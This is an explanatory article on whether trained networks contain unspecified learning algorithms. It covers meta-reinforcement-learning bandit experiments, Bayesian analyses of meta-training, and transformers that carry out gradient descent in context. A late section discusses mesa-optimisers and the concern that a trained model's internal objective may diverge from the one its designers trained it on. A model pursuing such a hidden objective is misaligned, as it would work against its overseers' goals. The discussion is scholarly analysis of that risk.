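# Algorithm-implicit and algorithm-explicit learning: whether a trained model can contain a learning algorithm that nobody specified

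## What a learning algorithm is, and what makes one explicit or implicit

Machine learning means building computer programs that make predictions by generalising from examples. These programs need a rule for turning examples into predictions, and for most of the field's history people have written that rule themselves. For example, a program might name a flower by finding the most similar flower in its records, or it might adjust the numbers in a formula until the formula fits the records, and in both cases anyone can read the procedure it follows.

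A neural network is a large formula whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. Even after engineers freeze the weights, some networks get better at an unfamiliar task as the number of examples in their input grows, using a procedure that nobody wrote. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) proposed calling a learning system algorithm-explicit if its designers wrote down the procedure that turns data into predictions, and algorithm-implicit if only the trained weights determine that procedure. In an algorithm-implicit system, the procedure shows only in how predictions change with the examples.

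### From examples to predictions

Woerner and colleagues formally define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels, a probability distribution over input-label pairs, and a loss function that measures how bad a wrong label is. The learner gets a few labelled pairs, called the support set S, and must predict the label of a new input x, called the query. A predictor f is a function from inputs to labels, and its risk is its average loss on fresh pairs from the task.

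A learning algorithm A is a function that takes a support set and returns a predictor:

A(S) = f

This is close to standard notation. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) defines a learner the same way, using h for the predictor.

Given a support set of two pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3, the one-nearest-neighbour rule finds the support input closest to the query, which is 2, and returns its label, 4. The designer specifies the distance measure, the number of neighbours to use and, if there are several, how to combine their labels. The rule learns nothing beyond the stored examples.

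Gradient descent starts instead from a model with an adjustable weight, here y = wx, and moves the weight in whichever direction reduces the error. Let the loss be half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

Its slope is 5w − 10, which is −10 at the starting value w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves w to 1, and the prediction for the query is 3. The designer has specified the form of the model, the loss, the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. The data determine only the final value of w.

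Least squares finds the w with the smallest loss by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which gives w = 2, and returns 6. All three procedures are explicit, but they give three different answers. They differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictors over others that fit the data equally well, and in how far they go in fitting the data (one gradient step stops halfway).

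There is another way to set up the problem. Woerner and colleagues define a demonstration-conditioned inference function g, which takes the support set and the query together and returns a prediction, with no separate predictor in between:

g(S, x) = ŷ

The two setups are interchangeable. Given a learning algorithm A, define g(S, x) as A(S)(x), the result of running the algorithm on S and applying the resulting predictor to the query x. Conversely, given g, holding S fixed and letting x vary gives a function from inputs to labels, which is a predictor. The rule that assigns this predictor to S is a learning algorithm. The notation in Pestov (2021), *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, reflects this equivalence. He defines a learning rule as a map from a sample and a point to a label, and writes its value as g(σ)(x), where σ is the sample.

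The equivalence has two minor conditions. Woerner and colleagues state it for a deterministic g, since a function that draws fresh random numbers for every query does not induce one fixed predictor. Their definition also treats S as a set, which has no order, but S has to be a sequence for the many networks that take in examples one after another and give different answers when the order changes. The equivalence implies that any deterministic network that accepts examples and a query, even an untrained one, has a learning algorithm in this minimal sense.

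### Meta-training

In the example, somebody chose to start gradient descent from w = 0. If many related tasks are available, a computer can search for a better starting value. This is a simple case of meta-training, an outer round of training over many tasks that sets the parameters of a system which will itself learn.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes meta-learning as treating entire tasks as training examples. The computer draws a task, adapts the system to a few labelled examples from it, and measures the adapted system's error on other examples from the same task. The outer training then changes the parameters to lower that error, averaged over tasks. Afterwards, researchers test the system on held-out tasks.

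Their own method, MAML, keeps gradient descent as the inner learner. With θ for the initial weights and α for the step size, the adapted weights after one step are

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss on the support set. This update rule is written down. Meta-training supplies θ, and optionally α, by differentiating the error after the step with respect to the weights before it. Suppose that in the toy problem all the training tasks were lines with slopes near 2, and that meta-training had settled on w = 1.8 as the start. The same written step would then give w = 1.9 and a prediction of 5.7, where the start at 0 gave 3.

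Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, learn only an embedding, a neural network that turns each input into a point in space. The remaining steps are written down in advance. The system averages the points of each class's support examples to get that class's prototype, then assigns a query class probabilities according to its distance from each prototype, with the nearest the most probable. Given the embedding, the predictor is easy to write out. With squared Euclidean distance, it is a linear classifier whose weights for class k are 2c and whose offset is −c·c, where c is the prototype of k.

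Such a system counts as explicit regardless of how much of its skill comes from the written part. Snell and colleagues list results for choosing among five classes of photographs from one example each, where guessing gets 20%. A nearest-neighbour rule, run on features from an ordinary image classifier, scored 28.86%. Matching networks, an earlier system that also compares the query with the support examples by cosine distance, scored 43.40%. With one example per class, both use the same written rule of picking the closest example, so the gain of nearly fifteen points must come from the embedding and how it was trained.

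Meta-training can also work without a written inner rule. A network with weights θ takes the support set and the query as input and outputs a prediction, so the network itself is the function g. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained such a network on sequences of labelled examples to predict each example's label given all the pairs before it. The training objective is the sum of the losses at all positions, with no term for how the network should arrive at its predictions. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the inner procedure is whatever the network does with the support set.

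"Implicit" describes only the inner procedure, and the outer training is still explicit. Kirsch and colleagues used Adam, a standard refinement of gradient descent, and so did Woerner and colleagues for TAIL, the classifier they built to go with their definitions.

Two kinds of network are most often used for this. One is the recurrent network, which takes in the examples one at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it recomputes at each step from the old state and the new example. The weights determine how the state changes, but they are frozen, so anything the network learns about the task must be stored in the state.

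A transformer keeps all the examples available and relates them through attention. An attention layer scores how well each item matches every item it can access, which may be all the items or only the earlier ones, depending on the design. The layer turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, then uses the shares to take a weighted average of the items' contents. If the shares depend on how close the inputs are and the layer averages the labels, the result is a soft version of nearest neighbours, which is how Snell and colleagues describe the attention in matching networks. In the toy problem, with shares proportional to e raised to minus the squared distance, the pair (2, 4) gets about 95% of the weight, (1, 2) gets the rest, and the prediction is about 3.9. In a trained transformer, however, the learned weights determine what counts as a match and what each layer averages,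 and there are many layers in sequence, so the architecture allows something like nearest neighbours but doesn't require it.

### What the distinction is about

Woerner and colleagues call a system algorithm-explicit when it is characterised by an explicit procedure A that maps a dataset to a predictor "or equivalently" to a function g. Their examples are nearest neighbours, gradient descent on a small network, and MAML. They call a system algorithm-implicit when it operates through a parameterised function g whose learning algorithm "emerges from the learned parameters" without anyone specifying it.

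Whether a system is algorithm-explicit or algorithm-implicit depends on how its procedure came to be specified. Having an A or a g doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since every A yields a g and every deterministic g yields an A. Nearest neighbours, for example, counts as explicit even though its A only stores the data and all the computation happens when a query arrives. Suppose an engineer meta-trained a network until it agreed with one-nearest-neighbour on every support set and every query. The network and the ten-line program it matched would compute the same map, but the network would be algorithm-implicit and the program algorithm-explicit.

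A large enough recurrent network can approximate any function of the dataset and the query. MAML, an explicit system, can approximate any such function that does not depend on the order of the examples, even though its learning rule is fixed as gradient descent. Finn and Levine (2017) proved this in *Meta-Learning and Universality* for a deep enough network after a single gradient step.

Their proof constructs a network with a chain of many weight matrices. One gradient step changes each matrix only by a matrix of rank one, but the changes across the chain can store much more than a change to a single matrix. They choose the initial weights so that information about the support inputs travels forward through the chain, information about the labels travels backward in the error signal, and the query's forward pass through the updated weights combines both. The result holds for squared error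 and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, but not for every loss.

So for some initial weights, one step of gradient descent approximates nearest neighbours as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't show that meta-training would find those weights. But it does mean that "MAML adapts by gradient descent" correctly describes the written rule while leaving the map from examples to predictions almost entirely unspecified. A transformer's code is also written down, and anyone with access can print its weights, but nobody has explained how those weights work as a learning method.

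Researchers have to infer an implicit system's procedure from evidence, and a single prediction is poor evidence. Suppose a black box receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with the query 3 and returns 3. One gradient step from zero gives that answer, but so do averaging the two labels, repeating the query, and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) if the penalty added to the loss is 2.5w². Without the pair (1, 2), the four rules give different answers. The gradient step gives 2.4, ridge regression about 2.67, the average 4, and the repeated query 3.

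Varying the support set in this way is the basic behavioural test. It can rule out many candidate algorithms, but it can't distinguish between procedures that compute the same map. For example, solving 5w = 10 directly leads to the same predictions as taking gradient steps until w converges (w = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2). Researchers disagree about whether matching predictions are enough to say that a network contains a given algorithm.

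### When a map from examples to predictions counts as learning

Under the bare definition, almost anything is a learning algorithm, even a function that ignores the support set and always returns the same predictor. Kirsch and colleagues therefore reserve the term for functions whose predictions improve as the support set grows.

Woerner and colleagues set a stricter requirement, based on a learning curve. For each n, the excess risk is the average risk of A(S) over random support sets S of n examples, minus the lowest risk any predictor could achieve on the task. A is a valid learning algorithm for that task if its excess risk never rises as n grows and converges to zero.

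Familiar explicit learners fail this seemingly minimal requirement, even though Loog and Viering report that most AI researchers expect more data to help. The one-step rule from the toy problem is an example. On data from the line y = 2x, it sets w to 0.2 times the sum of the squared inputs. With inputs 1 and 2, w is 1. Adding the input 3 raises w to 2.8, and adding 4 as well raises it to 6, three times the correct slope. If inputs of this kind arrive at random, the average error eventually grows without limit.

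The nearest-neighbour rule can also break the demand that expected error never rise with more examples, as Pestov notes, citing a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. Suppose three points of class 0 lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with probability 0.3, and one point of class 1 lies at the centre, with probability 0.1. With one example, the rule predicts that example's class everywhere, and its expected error is 18%. With two examples, there is a fair chance of drawing the centre and one corner. The other two corners are then closer to the centre than to the corner in the support set, so the rule gets both wrong. The expected error rises to 19.8%. It still falls to zero in the long run, so the rule breaks only this one demand here.

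Other failures persist even with unlimited data. Loog and Viering use the term "dipping" for learning curves that improve at first, then deteriorate and never recover. Many well-known linear classifiers do this on an easily constructed problem with one-dimensional inputs. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) describes a proof that fitting a linear regression by minimising the loss on the data, a standard procedure, can produce a risk that keeps oscillating however large the sample becomes.

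The strict condition can be met. For problems with two classes, Pestov constructed a rule that reaches the lowest possible error on every distribution and never gets worse on average as it receives more data, which Devroye and his co-authors had conjectured was impossible. The rule divides the inputs into cells, takes a majority vote in each, and splits a cell only once the data show that its labels are sufficiently mixed. But it was built to prove that such a rule can exist, and the methods people use in practice have no such guarantee.

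It would be odd to deny that a trained network learns just because its curve rises somewhere, since the same test would disqualify nearest neighbours. Experiments also can't show that a network passes the test, because the condition covers support sets of every size and experiments stop at some finite size. Researchers can instead check the looser requirement of Kirsch and colleagues, that predictions improve with more examples. But a network can meet this requirement by memorising its training tasks and using the examples only to identify which task they come from. Kirsch and colleagues call this task identification, and they separate it from more general learning by testing on tasks unlike any in the training set.

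## Recurrent networks that go on learning after their weights are frozen

In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) gave an early demonstration that a network can improve with more examples while its weights stay fixed. They trained a recurrent network on a series of regression tasks, each with a different function from the same family. At every step the network received an input x, along with the correct y for the previous step, and had to output the y that matched the new x.

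The network can learn within a task only because that extra input lets its state build up a record of input-output pairs. It needs this record to identify the task's function.

### From correct answers to rewards

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) applied this set-up to reinforcement learning, where a program isn't shown correct answers and gets only a reward that depends on what it did. The paper's simplest tasks were bandit problems. Two slot machines, or "arms", each pay 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the player doesn't know the probabilities. Testing one arm uses up a pull that could have gone to the arm that looks better so far, so a good player has to balance exploring against exploiting.

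The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps, and it had 48 units. Before each pull, it received its last action, the resulting reward, and the trial number. At the start of each episode, the computer reset the network's state and drew both payout probabilities at random between 0 and 1, then kept them fixed for 100 trials. Over 20,000 training episodes, a standard method called advantage actor-critic adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. The history of pulls and rewards serves as the support set, except that the network's own choices determine which examples it gets.

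Wang and colleagues then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. They compared the network with three algorithms that people had designed for such problems:

- UCB pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout plus a bonus, which is larger for arms it has tried less.
- Thompson sampling draws a possible payout rate for each arm, at random but in proportion to how plausible the evidence makes it, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
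- Gittins indices give each arm a value that includes the benefit of what the player may still learn from it.

Wang and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best arm's payout probability and that of the arm pulled, added up over the episode. For example, with arms at 0.8 and 0.5, ten pulls of the worse arm add 3 to the regret. The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and higher regret than Gittins indices, which Wang and colleagues treat as the optimal benchmark. *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) notes that, strictly, Gittins indices are optimal for an endless run in which later rewards count for less. The network's performance fell to chance when Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its inputs.

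The network's score is the average of the best five of 100 training runs with different settings. Wang and colleagues chose the five using half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so lucky results during selection did not inflate the score. But the ranking still reflects the method's performance after a search over settings, and a typical run may do worse.

### An inner procedure fitted to its family of tasks

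In another family of problems, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so each pull also gave information about the other arm. Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the player doesn't know which is which. If the first pull pays nothing, the other arm has a 90% chance of being the better one. A learner that starts out assuming that the arms are unrelated and that all payout rates are equally likely would only lower its estimate of the first arm's payout rate from 1/2 to 1/3 and leave the other at 1/2.

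On linked arms, networks trained on linked arms did about as well as Gittins indices and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms. Meta-training had therefore built the structure of the task family into the inner procedure, as an inductive bias that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Some of the skill carried over to new tasks. Training on pairs of 0.25 and 0.75 prepared a network for the harder pairs of 0.4 and 0.6 about as well as training on the harder pairs, but training on the harder pairs carried over poorly to the easier ones.

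A problem with eleven arms and five pulls shows how far this specialisation can go. One of the first ten arms, a different one in each episode, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encoded the position of the prize (0.2 meant the second arm). Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the prize arm four times gives an expected total of 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms one by one and staying with the prize if it turns up. The better strategy requires accepting a lower expected reward on the first pull, since the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average and a random pull among the others pays 1.4.

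The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the arm with the prize. Thompson sampling searched the ten arms, even when it started from the correct probabilities. It always pulls the arm that would be best if one particular guess about the prize were true, and that is never the informative arm. UCB did worse still, because it starts by trying every arm once. The network had the advantage of being specialized for problems like this, whereas the other two are general-purpose algorithms that nobody designed for them.

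### How the inner procedure differs from the outer one

Wang and colleagues argue that the procedure inside the network can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights. Part of their evidence comes from bandits whose payout probabilities changed during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning, updates the estimated value V of an option after a reward r by

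V ← V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. When payouts change quickly, old rewards are poor evidence and α should be high.

Wang and colleagues fitted this rule to the network's choices. A separate α for each block of ten episodes described the choices better than one fixed α, and the fitted α was higher in the blocks where payouts changed quickly. To check the analysis, they ran it on a Rescorla–Wagner learner with α fixed at 0.5, and it recovered that value. The outer learning rate was zero throughout the test, so the adjustment must have happened in the network's state. But the fit improved further with a term for choices that the rule could not explain, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was doing something other than Rescorla–Wagner with a variable α.

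They also tested the network on a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based reinforcement learning. A model-free method raises the value of whatever action came before a reward, while a model-based method uses knowledge of where each action leads. In the task, action 1 leads to state A three times out of four and to state B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better state varies from episode to episode. Suppose the learner takes action 2, lands in A, and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat action 2, but a model-based learner will switch to action 1, which is more likely to lead back to A. The network switched, even though the algorithm that trained it, advantage actor-critic, is model-free.

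Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other interpretations. For example, the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so meta-training could have stored the rule "after a reward in A, take action 1" in the weights. A network that followed this rule would pass the test without planning. But the rule differs from reinforcing the last action, so the inner procedure would still not be a copy of the outer one.

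The inner learning also worked on photographs that had not appeared in training. In a task adapted from a 1949 study of monkeys, each trial presented two photographs, one of which carried a reward for the whole episode. From the second trial on, the trained network always picked the rewarded photograph. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level with two stacked LSTMs, and 26% with one.

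Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) arrived at nearly the same design in *RL²*. Their network keeps its state across several episodes in the same environment. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights change only once every K episodes, while the state adapts throughout them. The objective is the total reward over all K episodes, so a network does well if it uses the first ones to explore.

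In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Wang and several of the same co-authors proposed that the brain learns in a similar way. On their account, dopamine, a chemical signal linked to unexpected rewards, slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and the cortex then learns quickly through changes in its activity. Their trained networks reproduced several findings from experiments on animals and people. These results support the proposal about the brain, but they don't show what procedure the artificial networks use.

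### A second algorithm, or a policy that uses its observations

Matthew Botvinick, who co-wrote both papers by Wang and colleagues, said in an interview that another learning algorithm emerges "out of thin air". Adam Scholl, who reported the remark in 2020, took the result as tentative evidence that training tends to produce learning algorithms that nobody set out to build.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the online exchange that followed that this was basic reinforcement learning theory. If the player can't see which arm is better, the best policy has to depend on the results of earlier pulls, just as a program playing the video game Pong has to account for where the ball is. Anyone who had worked out the best policy for a bandit would have predicted a network that explores first and then settles on an arm. Shah accepted both "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise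 to a separate learning algorithm" as reasonable descriptions, and objected only to treating the result as news.

Binz and Endres, who used such networks to model human choices, had already described them in both ways. They call the trained network a freestanding reinforcement learning algorithm, and say one can also view the whole procedure as a model-free method for problems with hidden information, where the hidden information is which task is current.

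The 2016 paper supports Shah's point about surprise. Wang and colleagues present their method as an extension of Hochreiter's and say they train the network to implement its own learning procedure. They gave the network the reward as an input, kept its state throughout each episode, and trained it for reward over the whole episode. Given those choices, a network that failed to learn within an episode would have been badly trained.

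Shah's argument predicts what a well-trained network will do, but not how. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, objected in the same exchange that the experiments gave no evidence about the networks' internal structure. This goes slightly too far, since the networks' choices did rule out a fixed learning rate, though they can't distinguish between procedures that would make the same choices.

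### Why meta-training leads towards Bayesian prediction

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what behaviour to expect in general. In their simplest example, the computer draws a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tosses it several times, and trains the network to predict each toss from only the earlier ones.

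Consider all the training sequences that begin with heads, tails, heads. They come from many different coins, more of which favour heads than tails, and in 3/5 of these sequences the fourth toss is heads. The network can't observe which coin is in use, so it has to give heads the same probability q in all of them. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which averages

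−(3/5) log q − (2/5) log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 3/5. A statistician who made the same assumption about the coins and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would get the same answer. After h heads in n tosses, the statistician's answer would be (h + 1)/(n + 2).

So nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. The rule comes from the sampling, because the coins that make a given sequence more likely also produce more of the training examples that begin with it. The same argument applies to any family of tasks that designers can sample from. TabPFN, a predictor for tables, applies it to a much richer family of invented tasks. The argument leads to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss for a known distribution over tasks. But it assumes that the network can represent this predictor and that training finds it,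 which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It also gives no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

The theory also suggests that the network's state should contain the number of heads and the number of tails, since these counts are enough to predict the next toss. Heads-tails and tails-heads can therefore lead to the same state. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its state in two dimensions. The states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts. However, the loss does not reward a network for keeping only the counts, and the researchers note that different training runs can produce different internal machines.

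*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction problems and four bandit problems, all simple enough to have a known optimal solution. The trained LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be translated into A's so that the same inputs then lead to matching states and outputs. They fitted a small neural network to do the translation in each direction. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents. This is probably because a trained network may keep different states for heads-tails-heads and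 tails-heads-heads, while the optimal agent has one state for both, and no translation can turn one state into two.

The success in one direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mikulik and colleagues found that the states of untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's states about as closely as those of trained networks did. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a fitted translation can recover any summary of the history, including the counts. If the translation can recover the counts, and the network's predictions are already close to optimal, the outputs will agree however the network arrives at them. Agreement was only partial in the other direction, which is a stricter test because it puts a computed state into the network and checks what the network's own output layer does with it.

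### The order in which the network learns

The way learning progresses also provides evidence. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared how a meta-trained LSTM with frozen weights progresses on a new task with how an ordinary network progresses when trained on the same task by gradient descent.

The first tasks had the form y = Wx plus a little noise, where x and y are points in the plane. The matrix W stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure how much. The ordinary two-layer network learned the strongly stretched directions first. It took about 9 times as long to learn a singular value 50 times smaller, while the LSTM took only 1.05 times as long. The LSTM also needed roughly a thousandth as many examples as the ordinary network. On curves made of five sine waves, the ordinary network took 6.4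 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, and the LSTM took 1.5 times as long.

When Rabinowitz used gradient descent to train the same kind of LSTM on a single linear task, the LSTM also learned the strong directions first, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference. The exact Bayesian solution, which for these linear tasks is ridge regression with a tiny penalty, learns all directions together, as the meta-trained LSTM did.

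The inner procedure is therefore not a faster version of gradient descent on a two-layer network, but it could still be gradient descent on something simpler, such as a single matrix. Rabinowitz drew inputs that spread evenly in all directions. With such inputs, each step of gradient descent on a single matrix reduces the remaining error by the same fraction in every direction, on average, so it too would learn strong and weak directions together.

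The meta-trained LSTM learned quickly, but it did poorly on tasks outside the family it had trained on. When singular values were larger than nearly all of those in training, it increasingly failed to learn their full size. After meta-training on curves that contained only the three faster waves, it did not fit the slower waves at all, though an ordinary network learns those first.

### Learned learners and mesa-optimisers

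Scholl presented the bandit networks as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, a term that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues worry that its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

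A network can learn without being a mesa-optimiser. To predict the coin, it can update its counts after each toss and output (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. Its predictions improve with data and are the best possible, but it doesn't compare alternatives or contain a score for comparing them. In a bandit problem, a network could likewise choose an arm directly from each arm's counts of successes and failures. A planner that worked out the consequences of every pull might make the same choices, but it would be a mesa-optimiser.

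Scholl countered that the model-based behaviour in the two-step task looks like search. But a stored rule that links rewarded states to actions produces the same behaviour. To show that one of these networks is a mesa-optimiser, researchers would have to find the alternatives it compares and the objective it uses to score them, and nobody looked for either in these experiments.

### What the designers specified

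Wang and colleagues specified the architecture, the inputs, the outer algorithm, the length of an episode and the family of tasks, but not how the network should estimate payouts or when it should stop exploring. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies, though, that the specified family of tasks, together with the loss and the available observations, determines how well any network can do. In prediction problems like the coin, these also determine the best prediction after every possible history. Meta-training determines how close the network gets to the best achievable performance, and by what mechanism.

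Designers can influence the learning procedure inside a network without writing it. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its average reward, and treats a gamble with unknown odds like one with known odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to the meta-training protocol that produced agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

Meta-training can also happen unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues consider a network that trains on a single endless stream of data. Because its memory is limited, its state must return to some value again and again. Each return works like the start of a new episode, in which the source of the data may be in a different condition. Ordinary training on the stream therefore amounts to meta-training on a family of tasks that nobody chose. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a network learns to learn.

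## Transformers trained on linear regression, and whether they run gradient descent

Linear regression is a good problem for identifying the algorithm inside a trained network, because statisticians have several exact algorithms for it and know where their answers differ. From 2022 onwards, several groups trained transformers on regression problems, froze the weights at test time, and tried to identify the algorithm the networks were using. They proposed gradient descent, ridge regression, least squares and something close to Newton's method. Some of these proposals conflict, and others describe different networks.

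### Linear functions in a prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on random linear functions. Each function had a list w of 20 weights, and each input x was a list of 20 numbers, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label of x was the dot product w·x, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The network had to predict each input's label from the input-label pairs before it. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new functions per step, or 32 million functions in all.

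Garg and colleagues compared the transformer with least squares. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, so they used the version of least squares that picks the shortest. With 20 or more, least squares recovers w exactly. They scaled the squared error so that always answering 0 scores 1. The transformer stayed close to least squares throughout, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have been looking up a similar function from training, since even the best match among the 32 million it saw would have given an error of about 0.2.

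The transformer also shared one of the failures of least squares. When the labels contain noise and the number of examples is close to 20, least squares fits the noise exactly, which requires very large weights, and its error rises sharply. The transformer's error had the same peak, although it was trained only on data without noise.

Other tests showed that the transformer imitates least squares well on inputs like those in training, but only partly on other inputs. Least squares doesn't depend on scale, so it still makes no error after 40 examples if all the inputs are three times larger. The transformer's error rose to 0.58 on these larger inputs, and to 0.30 on inputs a third the size of those in training. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer kept up with least squares for the first 10 examples, and then its error levelled off.

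Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on other kinds of function. On random decision trees, the transformer had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use. No known algorithm matches the transformer's predictions on this task, and Garg and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering such a transformer might reveal a new one.

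### One gradient step as a layer of attention

The case for gradient descent starts from a short calculation. Take the usual loss, half the summed squared error, and start from w = 0. Every prediction is then 0, so the error on each example is its whole label, and the slope of the loss is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, where the sum runs over the support set. A step of size α moves the weights to

w = α Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the query x becomes

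w·x = α Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A linear attention layer can compute the same sum if the score of each support example is the dot product xᵢ·x and its content is the label yᵢ. Ordinary attention turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, while linear attention multiplies each content by its raw score. Its output is Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and the layer's weights can supply the factor α.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient step predicts 3, as before. In the attention layer, the scores are 3 and 6, and the output is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3.

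With softmax, the prediction is about 3.9 instead. A single softmax layer that averages the labels cannot predict more than 4 here, however large the query, whereas the gradient step predicts 10 for a query of 10. The identity is therefore exact only for linear attention.

The formula can also be read as a sum of labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, without reference to gradients. A simple baseline in Garg and colleagues' experiment estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples, which is exactly one gradient step from zero with α = 1/n. Their transformer did far better, so a full-sized transformer must be doing more than one plain step.

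Several layers can carry out several gradient steps. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a layer can update the labels instead of storing w. In the example, the first step predicts 1 for the first label and 2 for the second, so the layer subtracts these amounts and leaves labels of 1 and 2. The next layer applies the same sum to the remaining labels and gets 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. Together the two layers predict 4.5, the same as two gradient steps.

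### Hand-built weights against trained weights

Training may not find weights that carry out gradient descent, even though such weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether it does, using a single layer of linear attention. They trained the layer on noiseless problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input, using new problems at every training step. They compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step. They tuned the hand-built layer's only free number, the step size, on 10,000 problems.

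On 10,000 further problems, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Because different algorithms can agree in this way, von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Doubling one of the layer's matrices and halving another leaves its output unchanged, so they corrected for such rescaling before averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones. The average performed as well as either original, whereas averaging two unrelated solutions usually works badly.

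The trained layer's loss also rose just as the hand-built layer's did when the inputs covered a wider range. A step size tuned to a narrower range is too large for such inputs, so gradient descent overshoots. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with each update multiplied by 0.75, its loss fell at the same rate as with repeated gradient steps, although it had been trained to be applied only once.

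Comparing the weights directly gives much stronger evidence than Mikulik and colleagues' fitted translations between internal states, which often worked for untrained networks too.

Von Oswald and colleagues say their trained transformers become mesa-optimisers. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimiser must run an internal search. A single linear attention layer computes the result of a gradient step without evaluating the loss or comparing candidate solutions. Whether this counts as search depends on how broadly one defines the word, and inspecting the weights can't resolve that.

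With more layers, plain gradient descent stopped being a good description. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped network, which applies the same layer twice, and a network with five separate layers. Both did better than the same number of gradient steps. They matched a variant the researchers named GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X is the matrix of support inputs, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a tuned number. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 along one direction and 1 along another. A step size that suits the first direction is too small for the second. With γ = 0.1, the update multiplies the inputs by 0.6 along the first direction and 0.9 along the second. The sums of squares become 1.44 and 0.81, so one step size now suits both directions fairly well.

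The looped network passed the averaging test against hand-built GD++ weights. In the five-layer network, each layer needed its own step size and γ for a close match, and averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence for the five-layer network and larger ones comes mainly from their predictions.

### What the best single layer computes

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the weights with the lowest possible training loss in a one-layer transformer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, as von Oswald and colleagues had observed. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix before the step, so that some directions get longer steps than others.

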